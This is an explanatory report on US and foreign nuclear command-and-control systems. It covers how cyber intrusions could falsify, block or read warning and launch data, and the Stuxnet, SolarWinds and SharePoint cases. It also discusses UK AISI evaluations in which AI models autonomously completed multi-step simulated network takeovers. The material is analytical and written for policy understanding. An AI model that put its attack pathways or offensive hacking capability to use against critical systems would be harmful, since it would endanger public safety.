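# Cyber-attacks on nuclear decision-making and weapons, and AI's effect on decision time in war

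## How a nuclear decision is informed and carried out

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people that connects a warning of attack to a leader's decision, and the decision to the weapons. A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons sees almost nothing of the situation at first hand and relies on decision information, which consists of sensor warnings, intelligence, reports on the state of the country's own forces, and advice from those who were able to join the call. Nearly all of this information passes through computers, so a hostile state could try to corrupt it or cut it off with a cyber operation (an operation against computers and networks). Armed forces are also bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into warning, planning and targeting, which could lengthen or shorten the time a leader has to think.

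The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the military services and commands. Nobody designed them as a whole. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, trace how they piled up over decades, program by program. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) gives NC3 five functions:

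- detecting an attack, warning of it and characterising it (working out what sort of attack it is);
- adaptive nuclear planning, which means changing or building strike options as a crisis unfolds;
- conferencing, so that the president and advisers can talk and decide;
- receiving and executing the president's orders;
- managing and directing the forces.

A Pentagon handbook of 2020 cuts the same work up differently, into monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management, and both lists circulate.

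### One warning, from satellite to silo

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives the fullest public account of what would happen if another country launched ballistic missiles at the United States. Knight-Boyle interviewed Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Besides the sensor data, they consider supporting intelligence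 and any existing crisis with the country concerned, either of which makes the president more likely to hear of the warning.

The conferences come next. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a sequence in which participants assess the warning in the first calls, coordinate a response in later ones as the signs of a launch grow stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the process works from the bottom up, with more senior people joining at each stage. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre or the head of Strategic Command would probably bring in the president immediately.

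While they talk, radars may begin to pick up the missiles. Five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can each detect objects about 3,000 miles away. Depending on where an intercontinental missile was launched, they could detect it roughly ten minutes after launch, about a third of the way through a half-hour flight from Russia.

The radars matter because two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles should confirm a warning of attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. Sunlight can sometimes cause a false reading in an infrared satellite, which measures heat, but not in a radar, which measures radio waves reflected off solid objects. Agreement between a satellite and a radar is therefore much better evidence of an attack than agreement between two satellites of the same design, which could share a flaw.

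The rule has limits. Only one kind of evidence is available for the first several minutes, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radars provide any. The sensors are independent, but their data goes to the same few command centres, so a fault or an intruder there could in principle affect both streams (this is an inference from the published layout, not a documented weakness). The United States is also adding many smaller and partly commercial satellites that lack the formal certification of the older nuclear warning systems. Hays asks how much weight their data should carry but does not answer the question.

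The president alone can order nuclear use. Advisers can explain and object, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president may choose one, ask for something else, or wait. Strategic Command can put together a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds. To give an order, the president proves his identity with a code on a card called the "biscuit", which does not unlock any weapons.

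The Pentagon centre turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. According to Knight-Boyle, this step takes about one minute. Crews take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with those in the message. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles could be launched after about fifteen. Commanders can recall bombers, but nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile in flight.

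### Always and never

The system for controlling nuclear weapons must provide both positive control, the assurance that the weapons will work when the president properly orders their use, and negative control, the assurance that nobody will ever use them otherwise. These requirements are often called "always/never", and Cortino and Murphy describe them as being in tension.

Five crews of two officers each are responsible for a squadron of fifty missiles. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes launch the missiles. An enemy could therefore kill or cut off three crews without stopping the launch, which is good for positive control. But two crews can also launch the missiles even if all six officers in the other three refuse. Requiring all five votes would protect better against a crew's mistake, and it would also let an enemy prevent the launch by killing or cutting off a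 single crew.

Some invented figures illustrate the size of this trade-off. Suppose an attack leaves each crew with a 70% chance of receiving the order, independently of the others. The squadron then launches about 97% of the time if two votes are required, and about 17% of the time if five are. Now suppose each crew has a 1% chance of accepting an order it should have rejected. Two or more crews would make that error about once in a thousand such occasions, and all five about once in ten billion. But assuming independence makes both rules look safer than they are, because a convincing forgery would reach every crew at once, and if it fooled one it would probably fool the rest.

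Locks involve a similar trade-off. Most American weapons have permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon from arming until the right code arrives. They stop a thief from using the weapon, but they also stop a loyal crew that hasn't received the code. Hays notes that the designers of these locks deliberately slowed the process to allow human oversight. Backup routes make the opposite trade-off. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can launch land-based missiles if the ground control centres are gone, which makes a retaliatory order harder to stop but adds another system to guard against unauthorised use.

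Neither kind of control ensures that the decision itself is sound. If false data misleads a president into ordering a launch, the order is still valid, the codes match, and the crews carry it out. Knight-Boyle rates an accidental or unauthorised American launch as extremely unlikely, but is much less comfortable about a launch based on miscalculation, where the only safeguard is what people do. This is the important gap for cyber operations, because an attacker who could change what the president believes would not have to break the locks or forge a code.

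### When to fire back

A country under missile attack can respond at three points, and each leaves it with different evidence.

Launch on warning means launching in response to sensor reports of incoming missiles, before any has detonated. It avoids the risk of losing land-based missiles to the attack, but requires trusting the sensors completely. Launch under attack, as Hays uses the term, means launching after the first detonations on American or allied territory. By then nobody doubts that the attack is real, although its size and even who launched it may still be unclear. Riding out an attack means absorbing the whole strike and then choosing a response, which gives the most information but relies most heavily on the forces and communications that survive.

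Sources use the term "launch under attack" differently. The Congressional Research Service applies it to a prompt launch before most of the warheads land, which would include much of what Hays calls launch on warning. Official statements therefore need careful reading. The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that it keeps the ability to launch during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy", and that its forces can withstand a first strike. This statement does not rule out any of the three responses. According to Hays, American plans contain elements of all three, and the government keeps its choice among them ambiguous so that no adversary can plan around it.

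Experts have long disagreed about whether the option to launch on warning is itself a danger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports that critics see the greatest risk of miscalculation in giving one person only a few minutes to decide. Knight-Boyle quotes former defence secretary William Perry and Tom Collina, who go further and argue that the system pushes a president towards launching. Defenders answer that no president has to launch early, because some US forces, especially submarines, would survive an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, they also argue that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack.

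The first answer is right that having an option does not mean having to use it, but that point is limited. The second answer depends on a false warning looking ambiguous. Many would, but a successful deliberate deception would look genuine.

### What an intruder could do, and what AI could do

A cyber operation can do three basic things to this chain: read what is in it, falsify it, or block it.

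Reading means copying information without changing it, such as the layout of a network or the whereabouts of forces, while the system goes on working as before. The imagined European crisis in Hays follows months of such intrusions, in which someone maps the weak points of NC3. Falsifying is an integrity attack, which makes information false while it still looks valid. An intruder might add a false missile track, erase a real one, or report a working submarine as out of contact. Blocking is an availability attack, which delays, stops or destroys information or communication. It might cut off a radar feed or prevent a launch order from arriving.

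Blocking, falsifying and reading information differ in how soon the victim notices. Operators usually notice a blank screen and can turn to a backup, even if they cannot tell whether an enemy or a failed component caused it. Falsification works only as long as nobody notices. Blocking mostly threatens positive control, since weapons that receive no order do not fire, while a forged order would threaten negative control. A forged warning bypasses both by misleading the people who decide whether to launch. Reading does not immediately harm either kind of control, but it gives attackers the knowledge they need to block or falsify information later, and a defender who finds an intruder may have trouble telling what the intruder came to do.

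AI in nuclear command can process data, advise, or act. Arguments about it often go wrong because people have different roles in mind.

Processing is the oldest of the three roles. The early-warning radars that the United States built around 1960 already relied on automatic filtering of cluttered returns, and by the 1970s satellites had software that picked missile plumes out of the background. Today's AI could take on more of this work, for instance by combining data from many sensors and discarding false signals from space debris, but Hays considers it so much faster and broader than the earlier automation that its safest use is far harder to judge. Advising is a bigger step. A decision-support system might simulate how an adversary would react to a given move, or bring up an option that tired people had overlooked. In the third role, the software acts on its own. Hays gives the example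 of communications software that detects jamming or a cyberattack and reroutes messages faster than any operator could.

The Department of Defense has committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" is harder to define than "executing" because processing data can gradually become advising. For example, a filter that discards a satellite reading affects what the president will hear, and a person may never see the discarded reading.

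How much of this is already in use is uncertain. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, think it highly likely that the United States has begun to integrate advanced AI. They infer this from Strategic Command's public statements, OpenAI's partnership with three American nuclear laboratories, and Anthropic's work with the Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate a model in the nuclear domain. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because such research and evaluation can happen without any AI software running in a warning centre.

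### Other countries, and what outsiders cannot know

Russia's arrangements broadly resemble the American ones. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast Cold War systems that link hundreds of sites and platforms under a single decision-maker. China's system is simpler, has less old hardware to work around, and can adopt new technology faster. As of July 2025, India and Pakistan both had a committee at the top. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority was also under the prime minister, with a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, effectively in charge of nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command centres close to the political capital and have less infrastructure overall, which allows tight control but means that losing one site could matter a great deal.

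To prepare for a blocked order, each British prime minister writes letters that tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all communication with home. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

Much of the rest is secret. The US government classifies the president's guidance on nuclear use, the rules for certifying NC3 systems, the workings of modern weapon locks and the procedures for passing on command if the leadership is dead. Public accounts rely on retired officials and older handbooks, and they differ even on simple facts. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four E-4B airborne command posts is always flying, while Knight-Boyle writes that one is always ready to take off within minutes. The difference matters for planning an attack and for estimating how the system would hold up in a surprise attack.

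Outsiders also cannot tell how often anyone has broken into these systems. If a government found an intruder in its warning network, both the government and the intruder would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

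## How attackers could reach nuclear networks, and what AI changes

For a cyber operation to mislead a president or stop a launch order, somebody must first get into the system. There is no public case of anyone doing this to a nuclear command network. A speaker in the Texas National Security Review podcast episode *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) noted that nobody has yet seen a cyberattack create nuclear effects, or a cyber threat lead a state to use nuclear weapons. The public evidence on access comes from related areas: the sabotage of an enrichment plant in Iran, official tests of American weapons, two break-ins at the agency that makes American warheads, and recent measurements of how well AI models can hack.

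### Why isolation is incomplete

The most sensitive military networks are usually said to be air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to the internet. An air gap shuts out the many attackers who search the internet for weak machines, and malicious software that does get inside has trouble receiving instructions or sending anything out. But people still have to build an isolated network, write its software, repair it and operate it, and each of these jobs brings in something or someone from outside. A warning network also has to take in data from distant sensors.

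Attackers could reach equipment through its suppliers long before the internet. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defence secretary, describes an early case in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). In an operation that began in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence rigged 16 electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad to transmit every keystroke. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off, and the Board considered planted flaws in complex systems extremely difficult to find. The Board also reported widespread counterfeit parts in American military systems. This shows that parts of unknown origin got past the buyers' checks, though it is not evidence of sabotage, since most counterfeiters presumably want money.

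Each software update brings outside code into an isolated network, but refusing updates leaves known flaws unfixed. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a weapon programme that had to install security fixes within 21 days of release, although fully testing one could take months. Some deployed systems can receive fixes only when they return to particular locations.

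Physical access is another route. In 2008 an infected flash drive led to a significant compromise of classified Defense Department networks, a case the Board also cites. One weapon system in GAO's review kept out remote users but not insiders, who have permission to use the system, or "near-siders", who only get close to it, such as visitors touring a ship.

Several programme officials told GAO that they considered their weapons more secure than other systems, and noted that the weapons typically had no direct internet connection. GAO answered that radio and radar receivers also take in outside signals, and that an attacker may be able to move between systems that are only indirectly linked.

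The Congressional Research Service estimates that American NC3 contains 250 separate systems, all of which must be defended. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each system had a 1% chance of suffering an intrusion in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance of an intrusion into at least one of them would be about 92%. A determined state will probably get into something. An attacker who needs one specific radar feed at a specific moment is much less likely to succeed, unless links between systems allow access to that feed from a system that was easier to enter.

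### Stuxnet

The best-documented case of malicious software entering an isolated facility is Stuxnet, which a Belarusian security company discovered in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on removable drives. The security company Symantec traced the infections it had recorded to five organisations in Iran, and Kaspersky, another security company, later identified several of them as firms that worked on industrial control systems. Someone with legitimate business at the plant most likely carried the software in, knowingly or not, but accounts differ on who it was.

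Inside the plant, Stuxnet looked for a particular arrangement of equipment. When it found one, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists and researchers widely attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it.

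Stuxnet showed that an air gap is not enough to keep out a patient state, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could manipulate nuclear command in a crisis. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant, Natanz, and the damage built up over months, so the exact day a centrifuge broke mattered little. Someone trying to falsify a missile warning or block an order would need the hidden software to work within a particular half hour, possibly years after planting it, and might have no way to send it a signal. Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz, which is how outsiders found it.

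States have continued to use such methods against nuclear facilities. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in Operation Midnight Hammer, its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear sites. However, enrichment plants differ from command networks, and the acknowledgement gives little information about what the cyber operation reached.

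### What official reviewers found

After an 18-month study, the Defense Science Board's task force concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-resourced opponent. Part of its evidence came from the Pentagon's red teams, which play the enemy in exercises. Small teams using tools from the internet typically caused so much disruption that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion.

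The Board's finding on nuclear forces was narrower, and it concerned a missing assessment rather than a known vulnerability. The military regularly evaluated these forces for reliability and readiness, but had not assessed most of the systems end to end against the most capable attackers. A 2007 Air Force study of land-based missiles had covered only part of the question. The Board's first recommendation was to make Strategic Command responsible for keeping NC3 and the delivery systems available under such an attack. A later Board task force advised that new nuclear weapons systems should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network.

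GAO reported that tests between 2012 and 2017 found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that were tested. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One test official objected that such timings mean little, since a determined enemy could spend months or years trying to get in.

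The failures to detect intrusions may be more worrying than the weak passwords. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. In another test, the detection software correctly identified the intrusion, but its status was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. When a third team forced a system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Repairs were also slow. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

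GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them were nuclear. Engineers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service, and some programme officials dismissed certain test results as unrealistic. But the tests were limited in scope and did not reflect the full range of threats, and GAO thought the department probably knew of only a fraction of its vulnerabilities.

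GAO's follow-up reports are mixed. GAO (2021) found that the department was doing more cyber testing but had awarded some contracts without cybersecurity requirements. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (GAO, 2026) reports that fewer major programmes than a year earlier completed cybersecurity assessments before key events. Among programmes on a faster track, 4 of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving to another track, compared with 3 of 12 the previous year.

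One of the programmes testing late is a new radar for the B-52 bomber, which flies both nuclear and conventional missions. The Air Force plans to run two key cybersecurity tests only after production has started, although department guidance recommended running them during development, when flaws are easier to fix. These 2026 findings cover only the timing of tests, so they do not show whether American weapons are easier or harder to break into than they were in 2018.

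### Two breaches at the warhead agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, designs, produces, maintains and dismantles American nuclear warheads. It does not send launch orders. Hackers have reached its networks at least twice.

The first breach came to light in December 2020. Intruders had hidden malicious code in a routine update to SolarWinds's network-management software, and thousands of customers installed it. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Energy Department said its investigation had so far found the malicious code only on business networks, and that the intrusion had not affected essential national security functions, including those of the NNSA.

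In July 2025 attackers breached the NNSA network through a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software. The Energy Department's press secretary confirmed the breach, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). Attackers began exploiting the flaw at the department on 18 July. According to CPO Magazine, a spokesperson said that the attack affected only a limited number of systems and that its impact was minimal, partly because the department made wide use of Microsoft's cloud service.

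Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites one unnamed person, who knew of no compromise of sensitive or classified information. The report appeared only five days after the intrusion began, when investigators might not have known everything. It is also unclear who entered the network. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft named three Chinese groups that had exploited the flaw from as early as 7 July. Microsoft was still investigating other actors, and knowing which groups used the flaw does not show which of them entered a particular network.

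According to public accounts, both intrusions reached office computing, one of three environments that GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) examined at the NNSA. The second covers factory equipment and building controls, and the third covers computing inside warheads or in contact with them. GAO checked each against six basic practices for managing cyber risk, such as assigning responsibilities and monitoring continuously. The NNSA had fully adopted four of the six for its office computing and none for its factory systems. It had most of them in place or under way for the weapons themselves, but lacked a strategy for the threats specific to weapons.

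GAO also found that three of the seven contractors running NNSA sites did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. A subcontractor may hold sensitive designs on a network that is much easier to break into than the NNSA's own.

The NNSA has since carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations, several of them through a revised directive in September 2024. Most of these measures are plans, duties and budget requests. They should help, but the 2025 breach came later, through a flaw in a supplier's product that a directive could not have removed.

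### How well AI models can hack

Much of hacking consists of patiently searching for a flaw in a program or a badly protected account, then moving from one machine to the next in many small steps. AI models have quickly become good at this.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all attempts.

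By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range focuses on operational technology, the kind of equipment that runs factories. The earlier version had failed there because it could not get past the office part of the network.

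AISI also tests models on shorter, self-contained cyber tasks and measures how long a task they can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a roughly sixfold increase per year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend and solved nearly every task in the test set.

AISI describes how The Last Ones differs from a defended military network. The model started with access to the network, so the test did not measure how it would cross an air gap. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

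A rough calculation suggests that alert operators could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the newer Mythos's success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. With a 10% chance per step, it would fall to about 2%. These detection rates are invented, and real ones would vary from step to step. GAO's account of operators who ignored a permanently red display suggests that some networks would be much easier to attack than their equipment should allow.

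### Do these models undermine confidence in nuclear arsenals?

Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, argues that Mythos broke down the barrier between hacking by states and hacking by everyone else, because it could in theory exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. His claim is about hacking in general. It applies to nuclear weapons only if their networks contain similar flaws, an attacker could reach those networks, and governments could no longer be sure nobody had done so.

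*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* quotes a warning by Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, made before the current AI models existed, that cyber threats "could undermine confidence in the nuclear deterrent". Confidence can suffer even without an intrusion, because failing to find one does not prove that none occurred.

In 2013, the Defense Science Board expected American deterrence to remain viable only because the most dangerous attackers were a few states with much to lose, and because the United States was confident it could identify who was behind a catastrophic attack. Both reasons would weaken if AI gave many more groups the same abilities. But the attackers the Board described could spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in well-protected systems. An AI model that finds existing flaws is closer to what the Board called the middle tiers. It does not provide a corrupt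 supplier or a recruited technician, although it might help someone choose which supplier to target.

Age and obscurity offer some protection. NNSA officials told GAO that current warheads generally contain little computing that is at risk, because they rely on older technology, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. Custom military software is probably also harder for an AI model to attack than a common browser, since far less about it is public. But newer warheads due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more computing and so be more exposed. This protection also covers the warheads better than the networks around them, and the Board reported that intruders had already taken large amounts of design information from contractors and the department.

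A stronger reply is that nuclear networks are isolated, though isolation does not guarantee safety. AISI's results do not suggest that a model can reach a machine it has no route to. But a model can attack the subcontractor, the maintenance firm or the software company, all of which are online, at much lower cost than a team of human experts. Getting from there into the isolated network would still be difficult and would depend on people, hardware or updates, as it did with Stuxnet.

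Defenders can use the same models. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list more resilient deterrence among the opportunities of commercial technology and new vulnerabilities among its risks. A government can also let a model examine a system's full source code and run attacks against a copy of the system, which its enemies usually can't do. But if testing a fix for a missile or an aircraft takes months, an attacker who finds the same flaw has those months to use it. Speeding up repairs may therefore do more to protect military systems than finding flaws sooner.

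Experts disagree about whether all this makes nuclear crises more dangerous. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, accepts that digital technology has made nuclear forces more effective and may have added strategic weaknesses, but describes the current understanding of when cyber operations cause instability as full of contradictory assumptions. A state planning to disable an opponent's arsenal would also face uncertainty, because it would have to trust that its hidden access still worked on the day and could not test this fully without risking discovery.

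## False information reaching nuclear decision-makers

An intruder who gets into a warning network has not yet changed anyone's mind. Decision information is corrupt when it gives leaders a false picture of something that matters to a nuclear decision, or when it is accurate but they no longer trust it. This can take four forms:

- A false alarm reports an attack that is not happening.
- A hidden attack is real, but the warning system shows nothing or shows it too late.
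- A false picture of one's own forces makes working weapons look lost, or disabled weapons look ready.
- Lost confidence means that the system is sound but leaders doubt its reports.

A state has little reason to convince a nuclear-armed rival that missiles are on the way, since the rival might fire back. It has more reason to hide an attack of its own. In *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) therefore think a faked attack would most plausibly come from a non-state group or a third party, and that a state would be more likely to mask a real one. Conventional war offers a possible precedent for masking. Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences when it raided a nuclear facility in 2007, according to Lindsay (2019) in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*.

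A leader who wrongly believes that some of their own nuclear weapons are out of action might back down in a crisis, or might feel pressed to use whatever still seems to work. In 2010 a hardware failure cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. The operators were right that they had lost contact, but an intruder might fake the same kind of failure.

The opposite error, believing that disabled weapons are ready, leads to what Lindsay calls the cyber commitment problem. Suppose one country has secretly disabled most of a rival's missiles. It expects to do well in a war, while the rival still expects its missiles to deter one. Revealing the sabotage would settle the disagreement, but the rival would then repair the missiles. So the attacker keeps it secret, and neither side backs down because each believes it has the advantage. Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations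 could lead to nuclear escalation and considers this the most dangerous, because it can happen even if everyone thinks clearly. He concedes that such sabotage would be very hard to carry out.

Loss of confidence in nuclear systems is probably the easiest harm to cause. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that a false but credible claim to have planted malicious code could undermine trust as much as the code itself. A few genuine documents stolen from a contractor could make such a claim more believable, even if the thief had never reached a warning network, though this is conjecture.

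### Two imaginary attacks on American screens

The closest public evidence on corrupted warning data comes from accidents. The two best documented happened in the American warning system within seven months of each other.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD falsely showed a huge Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, reports that ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Other National Security Archive material puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command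 centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and did not look like a local glitch.

The false warning came from software that tested the warning computers with a simulated attack and had somehow fed the live displays. Press reports blamed an operator for loading the wrong tape, but the cause was less clear than that. The commander of NORAD wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

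The sensors exposed the error. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles. (A one-line summary from the National Security Archive has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That is hard to square with the other accounts, and little should rest on it.)

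The simulated attack that accidentally appeared on NORAD's displays in 1979 was complete, realistic and already inside the system, so an intruder might not have had to invent one. But the simulation reached only the processed displays and did not create matching signals in the satellites and radars. The accident does not show that an outsider could have created those signals, or even started the simulation. NORAD responded by building a separate site for developing and testing software. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO expected this site to prevent a repetition.

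The next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980, was less convincing. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated it, describes the sequence of events. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. According to a declassified account in the National Security Archive, the Pentagon's screens began showing missiles twelve minutes after the first false display and soon showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

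Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different data. The last two reasons would probably not have helped against a competent forger, who would choose plausible numbers and send the same ones to every command post.

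The cause was a faulty chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in equipment that put NORAD's findings into messages. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. It did so again on 6 June, while engineers were running the equipment in the same setup to find the fault. Defense Secretary Harold Brown later told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

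Before the repairs of 1980, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. Engineers added a display that showed the outgoing messages, changed the format of the test messages, and installed a check that compares each message with a number calculated from its contents. This check catches errors caused by a failing chip, but it does not stop a forger who can alter the message and recalculate the number. Stopping a forger requires a cryptographic code and a secret key. The repairs therefore made accidents less likely but provide little evidence about protection against an intruder.

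The danger posed by the two episodes is still disputed. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people correctly judged the data at every step. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both can be true, since a crisis can begin well short of a launch. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials put too much faith in their safeguards and that the same alarms could have had worse consequences during a period of tension or a Soviet missile test.

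Sources disagree on the date of one famous false alarm. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounted that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then a second call reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. The hour and the 2s in the missile counts fit June better, but Gates also mentioned exercise tapes, which fit November.

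### Sunlight and a research rocket

In the two best-known false alarms on the Russian side, the sensors had detected something real, but the software or the crews misidentified it.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. In later interviews he said he did so because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He said he could not be sure until some 23 minutes later, when any real missile would have landed. Much of this account depends on Petrov's own memory.

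Petrov's best reason to doubt the satellite warning was that the attack was too small to be plausible. An intruder who knew the story would show him hundreds of missiles. The lack of radar confirmation would still have counted against the warning, though, and the intruder would have had to fake the confirmation separately. In 1960 the false warning came from a radar, when an American station in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. Dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack, guards against both mistakes.

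On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews took it for a missile from an American submarine. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* treats this as a case of accurate but ambiguous data, since the crews had detected a real rocket. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened his nuclear briefcase. By most accounts, it took less than ten minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea. Analysts disagree about how seriously Yeltsin considered a response.

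The missing notification is the detail most relevant to cyber operations. An attacker who deleted or delayed such a message could make an innocent launch look hostile without tampering with a radar, and a ministry's office network is probably much easier to enter than a warning centre's. But the attacker would also need a suitable rocket to be launched at a suitable time, and could not control where it went.

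### How much two alarms should convince anyone

A warning is more convincing when other explanations for it are less likely. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a satellite and a radar each detect 99% of real attacks. When there is no attack, the satellite gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000 and the radar 1 time in 1,000. Suppose also that in peacetime the chance of an attack on any one occasion is 1 in 10 million.

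In 10 million such occasions, one would be a real attack, which the satellite would almost certainly detect. The satellite would also give about 1,000 false alarms on the others. An alarm from the satellite alone therefore means about a 0.1% chance of a real attack. The radar gives ten times as many false alarms, so an alarm from the radar alone means only a 0.01% chance.

If the sensors fail independently, both will give a false alarm on about one of the 10 million occasions, and both will detect the one real attack. So when both give an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 50%, up from 0.1%.

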